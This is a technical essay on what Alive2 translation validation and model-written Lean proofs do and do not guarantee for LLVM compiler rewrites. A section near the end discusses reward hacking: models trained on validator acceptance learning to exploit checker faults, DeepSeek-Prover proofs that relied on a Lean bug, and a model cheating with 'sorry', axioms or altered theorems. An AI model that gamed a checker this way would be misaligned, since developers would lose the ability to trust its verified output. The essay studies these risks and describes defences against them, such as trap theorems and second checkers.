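The original Alive looked for such errors by trying every allowed width. For one rule, which extends a narrow integer and then shifts by it, that meant checking 2,016 combinations. Alive2 checks only the widths in the code it receives, and nothing in that code shows whether someone plans to use the rewrite at other widths. The unchecked widths do no harm when a model rewrites one particular function, since the integers in that function keep their widths, but they can hide an error when a person or a model turns the checked pair into a compiler rule.

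### Memory

Alive2 also limits how many blocks of memory a function can use. Lee and colleagues argue that this limit doesn't cause Alive2 to miss errors, because a correct target never needs to observe more blocks from outside the function than the source does, and the limit still allows enough blocks for a wrong target's error to appear.

Other restrictions do leave out real executions. Alive2 unrolls the library functions `strlen`, `memcmp` and `bcmp` a fixed number of times and assumes that their inputs are short enough for that bound. If it covered only strings of up to three characters, a target that returned `strlen(s) & 3` instead of `strlen(s)` would pass, just like the counting loop. Lee and colleagues' encoding also ignores the possibility that a global variable starts as `undef`.

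A more serious gap in 2021 involved function calls:

```
int f(void) {
  int x = 1;
  g(&x);
  return x;
}
```

The function passes the address of `x` to `g`, which may change `x`, so replacing the last line with `return 1` would be wrong. But the version of Alive2 that Lopes and colleagues described assumed that calls never modify local variables, even if the function has exposed their addresses. Under that assumption, the replacement looks correct. The encoding that Lee and colleagues published the same year lets calls change such variables.

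Alive2 missed much more in 2019, when it compared only return values. It could not detect that a function stored 42 in memory where the original stored 3. Its developers later added the memory comparison, so a passing result from an old version may rule out fewer errors than the same result today.

### Leaving out undef and poison

A function with one 32-bit argument has 2^32 ordinary inputs and two special ones, undef and poison. Some errors appear only for the special ones. In *Alive2 Part 3*, Regehr compares the two functions above, x + x and x << 1, in the opposite direction. Replacing the shift with the addition is wrong if x is undef, for the same reason that y + y cannot replace 2·y.

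Alive2 would accept the replacement if run with the option `-disable-undef-input`. Liao and colleagues used this option to compare Alive2 fairly with their own validator, which doesn't support undef. In their test cases, undef could come only from the functions' inputs, so the option excluded it completely. But a compiler that checks whole programs cannot ignore undef as long as LLVM uses it for uninitialized memory.

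Another setting in Alive2's compiler wrapper excludes poison arguments. The most common LLVM error in the 2021 run was replacing `select x, y, false` with `and x, y`. The two differ only if y is poison, so with this setting Alive2 would miss the error whenever y is an argument of the function.

Even without these options, Alive2 doesn't check every possible input. It treats an argument as either entirely undef or not undef at all, although an LLVM value can have some undefined bits and some ordinary ones. Lopes and colleagues accepted this restriction to keep the queries manageable and expected it to hide few bugs.

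A user has to turn these options on, so the gap is a deliberate choice. But someone who reads only the published success rate may not know about it, so a paper that reports the rate should also report the options.

### Sources that are never defined

Refinement allows the target to do anything when the source triggers undefined behaviour. In one of Lopes and colleagues' examples from 2019, the source allocates four bytes, moves the pointer forward by `idx`, frees the memory through the moved pointer, and returns whether `idx` is 0. Freeing memory through a pointer that isn't at the start of the block is undefined behaviour, so the source is defined only for `idx` = 0. Alive2 therefore rightly accepts a target that always returns "true".

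If the source has undefined behavior on every input, any target passes. A function that always divides by zero could be translated to `return 8888`, for example. This is unlikely to matter for a function from a working program, since calling such a function would break the program. It matters more when somebody writes the source just for the check.

Preconditions are the main danger, because the source is undefined for any input that violates an `llvm.assume`. Suppose a language model generalizes a rewrite and proposes the precondition that x is less than 3 and greater than 5. No x satisfies it, so the source is undefined everywhere and Alive2 can produce a valid but useless proof of any rewrite. A less extreme mistake leaves only a few inputs that satisfy the precondition. For example, the faulty sample precondition in LLVM's contributor guide is true only for x = 1.

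Alive2's test for preconditions that are always false doesn't reliably catch this. The test covers conditions that Alive2 treats as preconditions, such as non-null arguments and the loop bound, but a violated `llvm.assume` counts as undefined behaviour in the source. None of the other queries that Lopes and colleagues described in 2021 checks whether the source has any defined execution.

A user can check for this problem by giving Alive2 two deliberately wrong targets, `return 0` and `return 1`, for the same source. If Alive2 accepts both, the source never returns a defined value within the bounds, because no value equals both 0 and 1. Hydra avoids empty preconditions by requiring each precondition to hold for the constants in the original example, so at least one case always satisfies it.

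### Documented misses

Lopes and colleagues measured how often Alive2 misses real compiler bugs. They picked 36 incorrect LLVM transformations at random from public reports by other people, and Alive2 detected 29 of them. It missed five of the other seven because it assumes that calls leave local variables alone. Another involved an infinite loop, which Alive2 doesn't support. The last involved a loop that needs about 2^16 iterations to exit, far more than Alive2 can unroll in practice.

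The researchers then edited the seven tests so that the loops ended sooner or the local variables became global. Alive2 found all the bugs except one, which it did not find within an hour. Their paper doesn't distinguish between bugs that Alive2 missed by accepting the optimization as correct and bugs on which it gave no verdict, so there may be fewer than seven wrong proofs.

Regehr and Livinskii, in *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool*, describe two searches for wrong code that Alive2 accepts. In the first, they generated random C and C++ functions without undefined behaviour, made a small random change to each, and ran both versions. They kept only pairs that gave different results, so Alive2 should have rejected every pair. The second search was a by-product of the superoptimizer Minotaur, which sends Alive2 huge numbers of candidates, most of them wrong. If Alive2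 accepted a wrong one, the compiled program might fail its tests.

Regehr and Livinskii summarized their results as "Not much!" The results are good evidence that Alive2 handles ordinary instructions correctly, but weaker evidence about loops, because the code Minotaur extracts doesn't contain any. They suspected that any remaining errors would be in features that neither search exercised much, such as function attributes, which tell LLVM what a function may do.

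Few documented miscompilations have passed a bounded check, and there seems to be no published case of a model's wrong loop passing Alive2 and later failing in a real program. This is only mildly reassuring, because most systems that use models this way are still research prototypes, and people have little reason to re-examine a rewrite that has passed. Also, the 36 bugs came from LLVM, whose developers write general rules. A model that rewrites single functions could make different mistakes, including code that is wrong only for large inputs.

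### When there is no verdict

Every system that uses Alive2 needs a policy for rewrites that Alive2 can neither prove nor refute. The policy affects which code ends up in the program and how accurate the model appears. Taneja and colleagues report 57 loops proved, 37 refuted and 31 undecided, so the model's accuracy on these loops is 46% if the undecided ones count as wrong and 70% if they count as correct.

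| Treatment of the 31 undecided loops | Counted as correct | Apparent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 57 of 125 | 46% |
| Leave them out | 57 of 94 | 61% |
| Accept them because they passed the tests | 88 of 125 | 70% |

Rejection is the only one of these policies that keeps the validator's guarantee, but it understates how often the model is right. In Liao and colleagues' experiment, Alive2 could not settle 11 hard rewrites in two hours, and 10 of them were correct.

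Some systems reject the code and ask the model to try again. In *VecTrans* (2025), a model restructures code so that the compiler can vectorize it, and a timeout or an error in Alive2 leads to corrective feedback, just as a real mismatch does. This is safe as long as the system never uses the unproved version. But the model may change code that was already right, and over several attempts it may drift towards simpler code that is easier to prove and perhaps slower.

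**Leaving out the cases** that Alive2 cannot handle limits the reported accuracy to code that it can handle, but does not settle what a compiler should do with the rest. PeepholeBench, the benchmark for agents' LLVM patches, leaves them out openly. Fang and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues made a similar selection before their experiments by choosing test programs for which Alive2 could already verify LLVM's own output. In either case, accuracy on ordinary programs could be quite different.

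**Falling back on tests** keeps more of the model's improvements, but the guarantee for undecided cases is only as good as the tests. In Taneja and colleagues' work, all 37 loops that Alive2 refuted had passed the tests. If the 31 undecided loops were wrong as often as the decided ones, about 12 would be wrong. The real number could be higher or lower, since the undecided loops were not a random sample. For Qiu and colleagues' IntOpt, this fallback raised reported correctness from 71.0% to 90.5%, so a reader needs both numbers.

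Better tests reduce the risk. The *VecTrans* system has a language model write the tests, then runs them on the original function, which must pass. For functions that return a value, it also runs them on a version that returns the original result with every bit flipped, to make sure the tests can detect a difference. These runs catch tests that are broken or check nothing, but they don't show that the remaining tests would catch a subtle error such as n & 3.

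**Checking at run time** postpones the decision until the program has its actual input. The Chain of Verification (CoV) framework does this for loops that a language model has vectorized. It filters out bad code with syntax checks and test runs, then tries to prove the rest correct with tools such as Alive2. For code that it can't prove correct, CoV adds checks that run as part of the compiled program.

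These checks need no limit on the number of iterations because they apply only to the current execution. However, they take time on every run, which can cancel out the speedup. CoV batches its checks and runs them in parallel to reduce this overhead. A program also needs a way to get the right result when a check fails, such as running the original loop.

CoV's developers tested it on 151 benchmark loops and three realistic applications, and report that it increased vectorization coverage by 13.9% over LLVM and 10.6% over GCC, both at `-O3`. Coverage measures how much code the compiler vectorized, not how much faster that code ran once the checks were included. It includes both loops that CoV proved correct before the program ran and loops that it still has to check each time.

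## What can go wrong when the check covers every execution?

If the code has no loops and Alive2 finishes its check, the unrolling bound doesn't weaken the proof. The proof still depends on a description of LLVM IR, on Alive2's code and on Z3, and a mistake in any of them can let wrong code pass. The proof also covers just one function at the IR level, and only the behaviours that refinement compares.

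### Rules that change after the proof

A rewrite that was correct when someone checked it can become wrong later, because LLVM's developers sometimes change the rules of the IR. Lobo and colleagues describe a C program that sets x to z only if y is positive, and later uses x only if y is positive. Where the two paths meet, the IR chooses between z and undef, and LLVM simplifies this choice to z. Undef may be any value, including z, so this was correct until LLVM's developers added poison. If z is poison, the simplified code can produce poison where the original produced undef, which refinement doesn't allow. LLVM still performs this simplification, and some others with the same fault, because programs would run slower without them.

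The next big change is the removal of undef. Between LLVM 10 and LLVM 21, developers eliminated 302 uses of undef from LLVM's code, or 58%. Most of the remaining undef values come from reading uninitialized memory, and Lobo and colleagues propose to make such memory poison instead. Some rewrites that Alive2 now rejects, such as replacing 2·y with y + y, would then be correct, but some code that is now correct would become wrong.

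C programs that use bit-fields can break if uninitialized memory holds poison instead of undef. Suppose a structure packs a 3-bit field a, a 5-bit field b and a 24-bit field c into 32 bits. To set a for the first time, the program loads all 32 bits, clears the lowest three, inserts the new value and stores the result. This works if the memory is undef, because the other 29 bits can stay undef while the lowest three get a value. If the memory is poison, the poison spreads to the whole number, so the program stores 32 bits of poison and loses the value of a.

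Adding a `freeze` after the load isn't enough. If another file has set b through a one-byte access, the other three bytes are still poison. The 32-bit load then returns poison, and `freeze` turns all of it into arbitrary bits, including b. Lobo and colleagues therefore add a load that freezes each bit before assembling the number. They also add a "byte" type for raw memory contents, because LLVM now copies small pieces of memory through integers, and a pointer copied this way loses the record of which block it belongs to.

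The prototype eliminated 11 of the 136 miscompilations that Alive2 finds in LLVM's test suite. It also removed 330 of Alive2's reports for the program Draco, but two new kinds of report appeared. One was a real fault that LLVM's developers had long tolerated for speed, and the other was a false alarm caused by Alive2's imprecise tracking of local variables. The new type made programs 0.8% slower on average, while turning uninitialized memory into poison caused no slowdown on average.

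Anyone who stores accepted rewrites for later use, as Minotaur does, would have to recheck them after such a change. LLVM's own tests can't always show what has changed. According to the forum post *Please don't use undef in tests (part 2)*, about a third of them trigger undefined behaviour, so Alive2 cannot tell whether the optimizations they test are correct.

### Bugs in Alive2

Alive2 can raise a false alarm or miss a real error. Regehr and Livinskii explain why misses are much harder to find. People read the reports that false alarms produce, but to find a miss they need a wrong optimization that Alive2 accepts, and LLVM doesn't produce many wrong optimizations. Language models do, so running the model rewrites that Alive2 accepts on test inputs could be a good way to look for misses.

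LPO's search exposed a fault in Alive2, but Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) mention it only in passing in *LPO*. They don't say whether Alive2 accepted wrong code, rejected correct code or crashed, so the fault isn't evidence of a false proof. The evidence of a false proof is better for the original Alive. Lee, Hur and Lopes, who later built a verified version of it, reported that Alive had declared a wrong optimization correct at least once.

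The work on undef shows how such a fault can arise. Alive2 takes shortcuts to keep its formulas small, and Lobo and colleagues found two that their new byte type would have made unsound. In one, if a function stores no pointers, Alive2 assumes that any piece of a pointer in memory was there before the function started, so it compares these pieces by equality instead of checking full refinement. The byte type breaks this assumption because it lets a program write a piece of a pointer to memory without storing a pointer.

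The second shortcut was to treat all bytes as parts of pointers when a function accessed memory only as pointers. Alive2 could do this because reading an integer as a pointer gave poison anyway. A new conversion instruction makes the difference between integer and pointer bytes visible. Lobo and colleagues changed the first shortcut and turned off the second for code that uses this instruction. Both shortcuts had been valid for the old language, so tests on old code would not have revealed a problem.

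### The solver, and what AliveInLean proves

If Z3 wrongly reports that no counterexample exists, Alive2 accepts a wrong target. A mistake in the other direction is easier to catch, because a person can check the counterexample by hand. Developers testing another verifier found and fixed such a bug in cvc5, a solver similar to Z3. Regehr and Livinskii's searches tested Z3 along with Alive2, and the results were as reassuring for Z3 as for Alive2.

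A more common problem is that the verdict can depend on the solver's speed. According to *Alive2 Part 2*, Z3 finds some counterexamples only just before the time limit, so the same test may fail in one run and time out in the next. This inconsistency is safe if the compiler treats a timeout as a rejection.

AliveInLean (Lee, Hur and Lopes, 2019) reduces the amount of code a user has to trust. It is a version of the original Alive written in the proof language Lean. It translates a pair of IR fragments into a logical formula, and its proof shows that if the formula has no counterexample, the target refines the source. A bug in this translation, such as a wrong condition for overflow, would make the proof fail.

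Users still have to trust the solver's answer, the formal definition of LLVM IR, and Lean. A proof based on an outdated definition would not help with the simplification of z and undef. AliveInLean also handles only peephole optimizations, and there is no such proof for Alive2, which has a much larger treatment of memory and function calls.

A verified program still depends on unverified software. *Who watches the watchers* discusses a version of the compression library zlib that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. Lean's runtime, the code that every compiled Lean program relies on, had a buffer overflow.

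### From IR to machine code

Alive2's proof doesn't cover LLVM's back ends, which contain about a million lines of C++ and perform their own optimizations. For example, the AArch64 back end can turn a call that compares two 8-byte pieces of memory into two loads and one integer comparison.

Berger, Briles and colleagues (2025), in *Translation Validation for LLVM's AArch64 Backend*, built arm-tv to check this step. It works as follows:

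1. LLVM compiles a function to AArch64 assembly.
2. arm-tv translates the assembly back into LLVM IR, which Berger and colleagues call lifting.
3. LLVM's ordinary optimizer simplifies the lifted code.
4. A modified Alive2 checks that the result refines the original function.

Lifting has to preserve exactly what the processor does. Dividing by zero is undefined behaviour in LLVM IR, but the AArch64 instruction returns 0. A direct translation would therefore introduce undefined behaviour that the assembly doesn't have. To avoid this, the code arm-tv generates first tests for the cases where LLVM's division is undefined, so one machine instruction becomes nine IR instructions.

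arm-tv also fills every register that has no guaranteed contents with an arbitrary value, which Z3 can choose. If the assembly wrongly relies on what happens to be in such a register, Z3 can pick a value that exposes the mistake. After a function call, arm-tv does the same to the registers that the called function is free to overwrite.

A validator that applies LLVM IR's pointer rules to assembly can reject correct code. Suppose a function stores 3 through p if p and q are equal, and through q otherwise. LLVM's back end always stores through q. This is correct in assembly, where equal addresses refer to the same memory. But in LLVM IR, q might point to the end of one block and have the same address as the start of p's block, and storing through q would then be undefined behaviour. Berger and colleagues therefore added an assembly mode to Alive2, in which any pointer may access any valid memory.

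Between April 2022 and July 2025, they found 45 previously unknown miscompilations, of which LLVM's developers have fixed 39. Many were in code that several back ends share. In one miscompilation, the source function sets bit 16 of its argument and then keeps only the bits in a fixed mask. One mode of the back end used the argument in place of the mask, so the compiled function returned its argument unchanged. Given 1, it returned 1 instead of 0.

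A more dangerous bug affected a function that loads 16 bytes from address p, replaces byte number i, and writes all 16 back. The back end reduced this to a single store at address p + i. If i is 20, the IR's result is poison, so the 16 bytes may end up holding anything, but the program must not change any other memory. The assembly overwrote a byte outside the 16, which an attacker who controls i might be able to exploit. The fixed version uses only the lowest four bits of i, so when i is 20 it changes byte 4, which is one of the 16.

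Berger and colleagues found no miscompilations in the SPEC CPU 2017 benchmarks. Most of the 45 bugs came from random programs and random changes to LLVM's tests, so the back end seems reliable on ordinary code. A language model's IR might be less ordinary than Clang's and might trigger such bugs more often, but nobody seems to have measured this.

Many functions are also too hard for arm-tv to check. With a ten-minute limit per check, 3.1% of checks on LLVM's unit tests timed out, compared with 40% on functions from SPEC. Other functions used unsupported features such as exceptions. When arm-tv returns no result, the compiler can't simply fall back on the original IR, because that IR has to go through the same back end.

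arm-tv has a larger trusted base than Alive2. Its first version did without LLVM's optimizer, but the code became complicated and simplified the lifted programs less well. Berger and colleagues then decided to trust the optimizer, and in a few cases arm-tv has reported a back-end bug when the fault was in the optimizer. The reverse could also happen. A wrong optimization could turn incorrect lifted code into correct code and hide a real bug.

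The check also relies on the lifter being correct. Berger and colleagues wrote one by hand for about 1,400 instructions and found numerous bugs in it. They derived a second from Arm's machine-readable description of its processors, which was almost completely correct from the start. It missed only 11 of the instructions in their tests, compared with 641 for the handwritten lifter. Using the more trustworthy lifter barely changed the number of timeouts on LLVM's unit tests.

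### Errors between functions

Alive2 checks functions one at a time, so it rejects some changes that are correct for the whole program. Suppose a function returns 2x and every caller passes 5. Replacing the function's body with `return 10` is correct in this program, but Alive2 finds the counterexample x = 6. Two changes can also be correct only when made together, such as adding 1 to a function's return value and subtracting 1 in every caller. Alive2 would reject both changes.

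These are false alarms, so a compiler that responds by keeping the original code stays correct. The danger is that someone gets used to ignoring alarms. One way to avoid them is to copy the called function into its caller in both versions and compare the combined functions. This works only if the compiler can see all the callers and the result is small enough for Z3 to check.

Alive2 also relies on what the IR declares about other functions. If an attribute on a declaration states that a function doesn't write to memory, Alive2 does not read the function's body to confirm it. Regehr and Livinskii suspected undiscovered errors in function attributes, including this kind. A system that lets a model edit declarations as well as function bodies should therefore check the new attributes separately.

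Separately compiled functions also have to follow the same convention for passing arguments. One of Berger and colleagues' cases was a function that subtracts a one-bit value b from a number n. The declaration specifies that the caller should sign-extend b to 32 bits, which turns a 1 bit into −1. But Arm's rules for Boolean arguments call for zero-extension to 8 bits, which gives 1. One mode of LLVM's back end compiled the function as if the register would contain −1, while another mode compiled it as if the register would contain 1.

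This matters because a function compiled to receive −1 can compute n − b by adding the register to n. If the caller passes 1, the result is n + 1 instead of n − 1. LLVM's developers decided that −1 was right. arm-tv had been written to treat 1 as correct, so it had flagged the mode that used −1 and could not have caught the mistake in the mode that used 1. Berger and colleagues corrected arm-tv, but they still worry that it may miss errors, because they have no complete list of the rules it should check.

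### What refinement leaves out

Besides speed, a proof of refinement leaves out some properties that matter for security.

Oh and Kim (2026) describe a C function that stops the program if `offset + 10 < offset`. The programmer expects the sum to wrap around to a negative number when `offset` is very large. But since signed overflow is undefined in C, the compiler may treat the test as always false and delete it. Alive2 would rightly accept the deletion, because the source has undefined behaviour on exactly the inputs where the test was meant to stop the program.

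A refinement check also doesn't cover timing. Take two functions that compare a secret 16-byte key with a guess. One always examines all 16 bytes, and the other stops at the first difference. Both return the same answers, so each refines the other. But the second runs longer when more of the leading bytes are right, and an attacker who can measure this may recover the key one byte at a time. A model that optimizes for speed may produce the second version because it often finishes sooner, and a refinement check would accept it.

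Refinement also allows an optimizer to remove code that overwrites a password in a local variable just before the function returns, since nothing in the program reads the variable again. When a program uses an undef value, the compiler may use whatever a register already contains. Lobo and colleagues point out that this can leak old data. A developer who cares about these properties needs separate checks, or has to keep models and optimizers away from the code that depends on them.

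### Does training teach a model to exploit the validator?

If a model is rewarded whenever the validator accepts its answer, it is also rewarded when the validator accepts a wrong answer. Fang and colleagues trained LLM-VeriOpt this way with Alive2. Suppose the reward also requires a speedup, and the model writes eight versions of a function. Seven are correct but no faster than the original, so they get no reward. The eighth is much faster because it skips some of the work, and Alive2 wrongly accepts it. Only that version is rewarded, so training makes the model more likely to write code like it.

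An ordinary search like Minotaur's might also come across a fault in Alive2, but it would have no tendency to return to it, so Minotaur's good record is only limited evidence about a model under training. On the other hand, a model can't learn from a fault it never encounters, and Alive2 seems to have few faults in ordinary loop-free code. The loop bound is a more likely target because exploiting it requires no bug in Alive2. A model would be rewarded for learning to write code that works only on small inputs.

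There seems to be no published case of a model learning to exploit Alive2. The closest evidence comes from mathematics, where developers train models on whether Lean accepts their proofs. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, reports that at least three proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, one such model, depended on a bug in Lean's front end. One proof used `apply?`, a command that only searches for useful theorems. Lean silently dropped the unfinished theorem, so its kernel, the small core that checks proofs, never checked it.

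In *A more robust RL pipeline?*, GasStationManager (2025) argues that this will keep happening, because a model that explores enough will find any fault that earns it a reward. Rute replied in the same discussion that the model may have mistaken the step for legitimate reasoning. GasStationManager later found that the command stood in for a proof of a true statement, which fits Rute's explanation. Three proofs are too few to show which explanation is right, and a better test would measure whether such proofs become more common as training goes on.

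AI systems can help people find faults in proof checkers. In July 2026, release notes from Lean (2026) described a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could use it to get any statement accepted as a theorem. Three days later, according to the postmortem that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. The disproof used another kernel bug, which Lean's developers fixed within an hour of receiving a report. Both cases involved a person, so neither shows that training alone leads a model to such faults. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* argues that training will do so if developers use formal tools as the gate that a model has to pass.

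One precaution, suggested by GasStationManager, is to add false theorems to the training problems as traps. If the checker accepts a proof of one, it has a fault. For optimization, developers could include functions they know have no faster version, or run every accepted rewrite on test inputs that are not used to calculate the reward. However, GasStationManager worries that discarding the models that fall into the traps may leave those that have learned to avoid them.

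A second checker can also help. Rute proposes a fast check during training and a stricter one for the final results. A second model is less reliable. In May 2025, GasStationManager asked o3 and Claude Opus 4 to judge proofs without access to Lean. Both noticed the faulty `apply?`, but both also rejected a difficult proof that Lean had accepted. An independent program works better if its bugs are different, though even that can fail. According to Lean's notes on the second kernel bug (2026), the external checker nanoda didn't share the bug, but Kumar had shown how one proof could exploit both that bug and an unrelated one in nanoda.

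## Can model-written proofs remove the bounds?

Alive2 has to fix an integer's width and the number of loop iterations before it can pass a formula to Z3. A proof assistant such as Lean can check a proof that covers integers of any width and loops with any number of iterations, but someone has to write the proof. Liao and colleagues used a language model to write the proofs. Their system, Trivet, settled 147 of 148 LLVM rewrites, including some with loops that Alive2 could check only up to a bound.

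### One argument for every width

One example is the rewrite of (x & y) + (x | y) to x + y. In any bit position, x & y and x | y together contain as many ones as x and y do: none if both bits are 0, one if they differ, and two if both are 1. If the carry into a position is the same on both sides, the result bit and the carry out are therefore the same too. Both sides start without a carry at the lowest bit, so by induction they agree in every position. The proof does not depend on the number of positions, so it holds for any bit width.

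*Verifying Peephole Rewriting In SSA Compiler IRs* (Bhat, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) presents Lean-MLIR and uses this rewrite as one of its examples. MLIR is part of the LLVM project that lets developers define their own intermediate languages, and it includes a version of LLVM IR. Lean-MLIR precisely defines the instructions of such a language in Lean, so that a user can write a source and a target and prove that the target refines the source at every bit width. To test their definitions of LLVM's integer operations, Bhat and colleagues ran each one on every input of up to 8 bits and compared the results with those of LLVM's optimizer.

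Writing the proofs was the bottleneck. Of the 435 rewrites in Alive's test suite, Bhat and colleagues could express 93 in Lean-MLIR. Lean's automation proved 54 of these, and they proved six more by hand. The example above needed a handwritten proof, even though the argument fits in a paragraph. According to Liao and colleagues, verified software often needs ten times as much proof code as program code. Few LLVM contributors would write that much proof for a small peephole rule when Alive2 can check the rule at one width in seconds.

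Some of this work can be automated without a language model. *How to Trust your Peephole Rewrites* (Bhat, 2025) describes a procedure that turns each side of an equation into a small machine, which reads the inputs one bit at a time from the lowest and stores only what is needed for the next bit. In the example, each machine stores one carry, so the pair has four possible states. The procedure shows that only two can occur, with both carries 1 or both 0, and that the output bits match in each, which proves the equation for every width.

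The method covers bitwise operations, addition, multiplication by a constant and shifts by a fixed amount. It doesn't cover the product of two variables, because the memory a machine would need grows with the width. Bhat and three co-authors presented the finished procedures at the SPLASH conference (SPLASH, 2025). The procedures solved every problem from *Hacker's Delight*, a well-known collection of bit tricks, but only 27% of the peephole rewrites from LLVM's tests.

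An even simpler method works for some equations that mix arithmetic with bitwise operations, such as Bhat's example x + y − (x ⊕ y) − 2·(x & y) = 0. Each bit position contributes its own sum, multiplied by a power of two, so checking the four combinations of one bit of x and one bit of y is enough. If both are 1, for instance, the sum is 1 + 1 − 0 − 2 = 0.

An SMT solver can also work with an unknown bit width if the formula uses ordinary integers instead of bits. Niemetz, Preiner and colleagues translated formulas this way in *Towards Bit-Width-Independent Proofs in SMT Solvers* (2019) and solved many of them. But the resulting logic is undecidable, so the solver may never reach an answer.

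Lean also has an automatic procedure for fixed widths, `bv_decide`, which checks a solver's proof instead of trusting its answer. Böving, Bhat and colleagues used it to verify more than 7,000 statements extracted from LLVM (*Interactive Bitvector Reasoning using Verified Bit-Blasting*, 2025). Checking the proof reduces the trusted base, but each proof still covers only one width.

### How Trivet builds a proof

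Trivet uses a language model for the arguments that these procedures can't find. One of its examples has two w-bit inputs, a and b. The source computes

y = (b + (w² − 1)) + a

and tests whether y < w². The target tests whether a + b < 1, which is true only if both inputs are 0. The additions involving a and b have the `nuw` flag, so they return poison if the unsigned sum doesn't fit in w bits. The source also assumes that y and w² have the same sign when read as signed numbers.

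1. **The theorem.** An ordinary program, with no language model, reads the two functions and writes a Lean theorem: for every width w above 0, the target refines the source.
2. **The cases.** The program lists everything that could cause poison or undefined behaviour. Here an input may be poison, either addition in the source may overflow, the assumption may be false, or the addition in the target may overflow.
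3. **The routine proofs.** If the assumption is false or the source returns poison, refinement allows anything that an addition and a comparison can do. Trivet proves these cases without the model.
4. **The holes.** In the remaining case, the source has a defined result. Trivet leaves two gaps in the proof: one for the claim that a + b doesn't overflow, and one for the claim that both tests give the same answer.
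5. **The model's part.** GPT-5.5, working as a coding agent, fills the holes. When Lean rejects an attempt, the model reads the error messages and tries again.

The main idea of the missing proof is that, if nothing overflows, y equals a + b + w² − 1, which is less than w² exactly when a + b is 0. But this fails at widths 2 and 4, where w² wraps around to 0 and w² − 1 becomes the largest unsigned number. The source then avoids poison only if a and b are both 0, and in that case y < w² is false while a + b < 1 is true.

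The assumption about signs rules this out, because the largest unsigned number is −1 when read as signed, while w² is 0. The rewrite would be correct without the assumption at every other width, so a developer who checked only 8, 16, 32 and 64 bits could delete the assumption and never see a counterexample.

A model under pressure to finish a proof might cheat. It could leave a gap, since Lean lets users postpone part of a proof with the placeholder `sorry`. It could also add a convenient axiom or replace the theorem with an easier one. Trivet therefore accepts a proof only if it meets four conditions:

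- Lean's kernel accepts the complete proof.
- The proof contains neither `sorry` nor `admit`, another placeholder.
- It depends only on Lean's standard axioms.
- The theorem and the definitions of the two functions are unchanged.

While one run of the model works on the proof, another looks for a counterexample. It proposes specific widths and input values, and Trivet evaluates both functions on them in Lean. For one wrong rewrite with two different widths, the model proposed 2 and 3 bits. The target then shifted a 2-bit number by two places, which gives poison, while the source returned 0. If Lean confirms the violation, Trivet turns it into a proof that the target does not refine the source. The model gets up to five attempts. Trivet stops one search as soon as the other succeeds. If both fail, the verdict is inconclusive.

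### A loop replaced by a division

For loops, Trivet's proofs use induction. In this example, all numbers are unsigned 64-bit integers, and the product a·b must not overflow:

```
src(n, a, b):
  assume a * b != 0
  x = n / a
  q = 0
  while (x >= b) {
    x = x - b
    q = q + 1
  }
  return q

tgt(n, a, b):
  return n / (a * b)
```

The source divides n by a, then divides the result by b with a loop that counts how many times it can subtract b. The target does both divisions at once. If a and b are both 1, the loop runs n times, which can be more than 10^19, so no practical unrolling bound could cover every input.

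The proof needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true each time the program reaches the top of the loop. Necula's equality between g·i + 3 and r was one. Here the model chose

q + ⌊x/b⌋ = ⌊n/(a·b)⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. The first term counts the subtractions that the loop has done, and the second counts those still to come. With n = 100, a = 3 and b = 4, the total is always 8:

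| q | x | ⌊x/4⌋ | q + ⌊x/4⌋ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 29 | 7 | 8 |
| 7 | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 8 |

The proof for all inputs has three parts:

- **At the start,** q is 0 and x is ⌊n/a⌋. The invariant holds because dividing by a and then by b, rounding down each time, gives the same result as dividing by a·b.
- **In each iteration,** q grows by 1 and ⌊x/b⌋ shrinks by 1, so the sum stays the same. It also follows that q can't wrap around, because it never exceeds ⌊n/(a·b)⌋.
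- **At the end,** x is less than b, so ⌊x/b⌋ is 0 and q equals ⌊n/(a·b)⌋, which is what the target returns.

The model also has to show that the target introduces no undefined behaviour or poison. This follows from the source, which already requires that a·b is not 0 and doesn't overflow.

A bad invariant can prevent a proof, but it can't make Lean accept a wrong target, because one of the three parts would fail. For example, the invariant that q never exceeds ⌊n/(a·b)⌋ is true throughout the loop, but it doesn't determine the result, because it would also be true if the source always returned 0.

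*Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes automatically finding a strong enough invariant as a long-standing challenge. According to *LimICE* (2026), language models often fail to write a completely correct invariant directly, so its system asks the model only for small pieces, such as individual comparisons, and combines them with a search. Trivet's model wrote whole invariants for all 14 correct loop rewrites in its test, but these loops all had the same simple form, and the model could revise its answers for up to two hours.

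### Results on 148 rewrites

Liao and colleagues took their 148 test cases from LLVM's GitHub repository. Half are rewrites with fixed widths, and the other half are versions of the same rewrites with the width left open. The time limit was two hours per rewrite. The comparison with Alive2 covers only the loop-free rewrites with fixed widths.

| Rewrites | Cases | Settled by Trivet | Trivet's mean time | Settled by Alive2 |
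|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no loop, fixed width | 30 | 30 | 647 s | 20 |
| Correct, no loop, open width | 30 | 30 | 722 s | – |
| Wrong, no loop, fixed width | 30 | 30 | 56 s | 29 |
| Wrong, no loop, open width | 30 | 30 | 66 s | – |
| Correct, loop, fixed width | 7 | 7 | 1,822 s | – |
| Correct, loop, open width | 7 | 7 | 1,674 s | – |
| Wrong, loop, fixed width | 7 | 6 | 208 s | – |
| Wrong, loop, open width | 7 | 7 | 89 s | – |

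Half of the 30 tests are hard cases, and Alive2 proved only five of those, so its total of 20 proofs doesn't show how it would do on ordinary rewrites. Alive2 needed less than a second for each of the 15 easy tests, while Trivet took about eight minutes on average. Trivet also proved all 15 hard ones, each within 21 minutes. It proved (x / y) · y ≤ x, on which Alive2 had timed out, in less than six minutes. It makes sense to run Alive2 first and use Trivet for the rewrites that Alive2 can't settle.

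Liao and colleagues also had the model write complete Lean proofs without the prepared cases and holes. It still settled 121 of the 148 rewrites, so much of Trivet's success comes from the model itself. The preparation made the proofs much cheaper, though. These are the average costs for the rewrites that both versions settled:

| Task | With preparation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Proof, no loop | $1.47 | $13.23 |
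| Counterexample, no loop | $0.08 | $3.15 |
| Proof, loop | $2.93 | $12.70 |
| Counterexample, loop | $0.24 | $2.29 |

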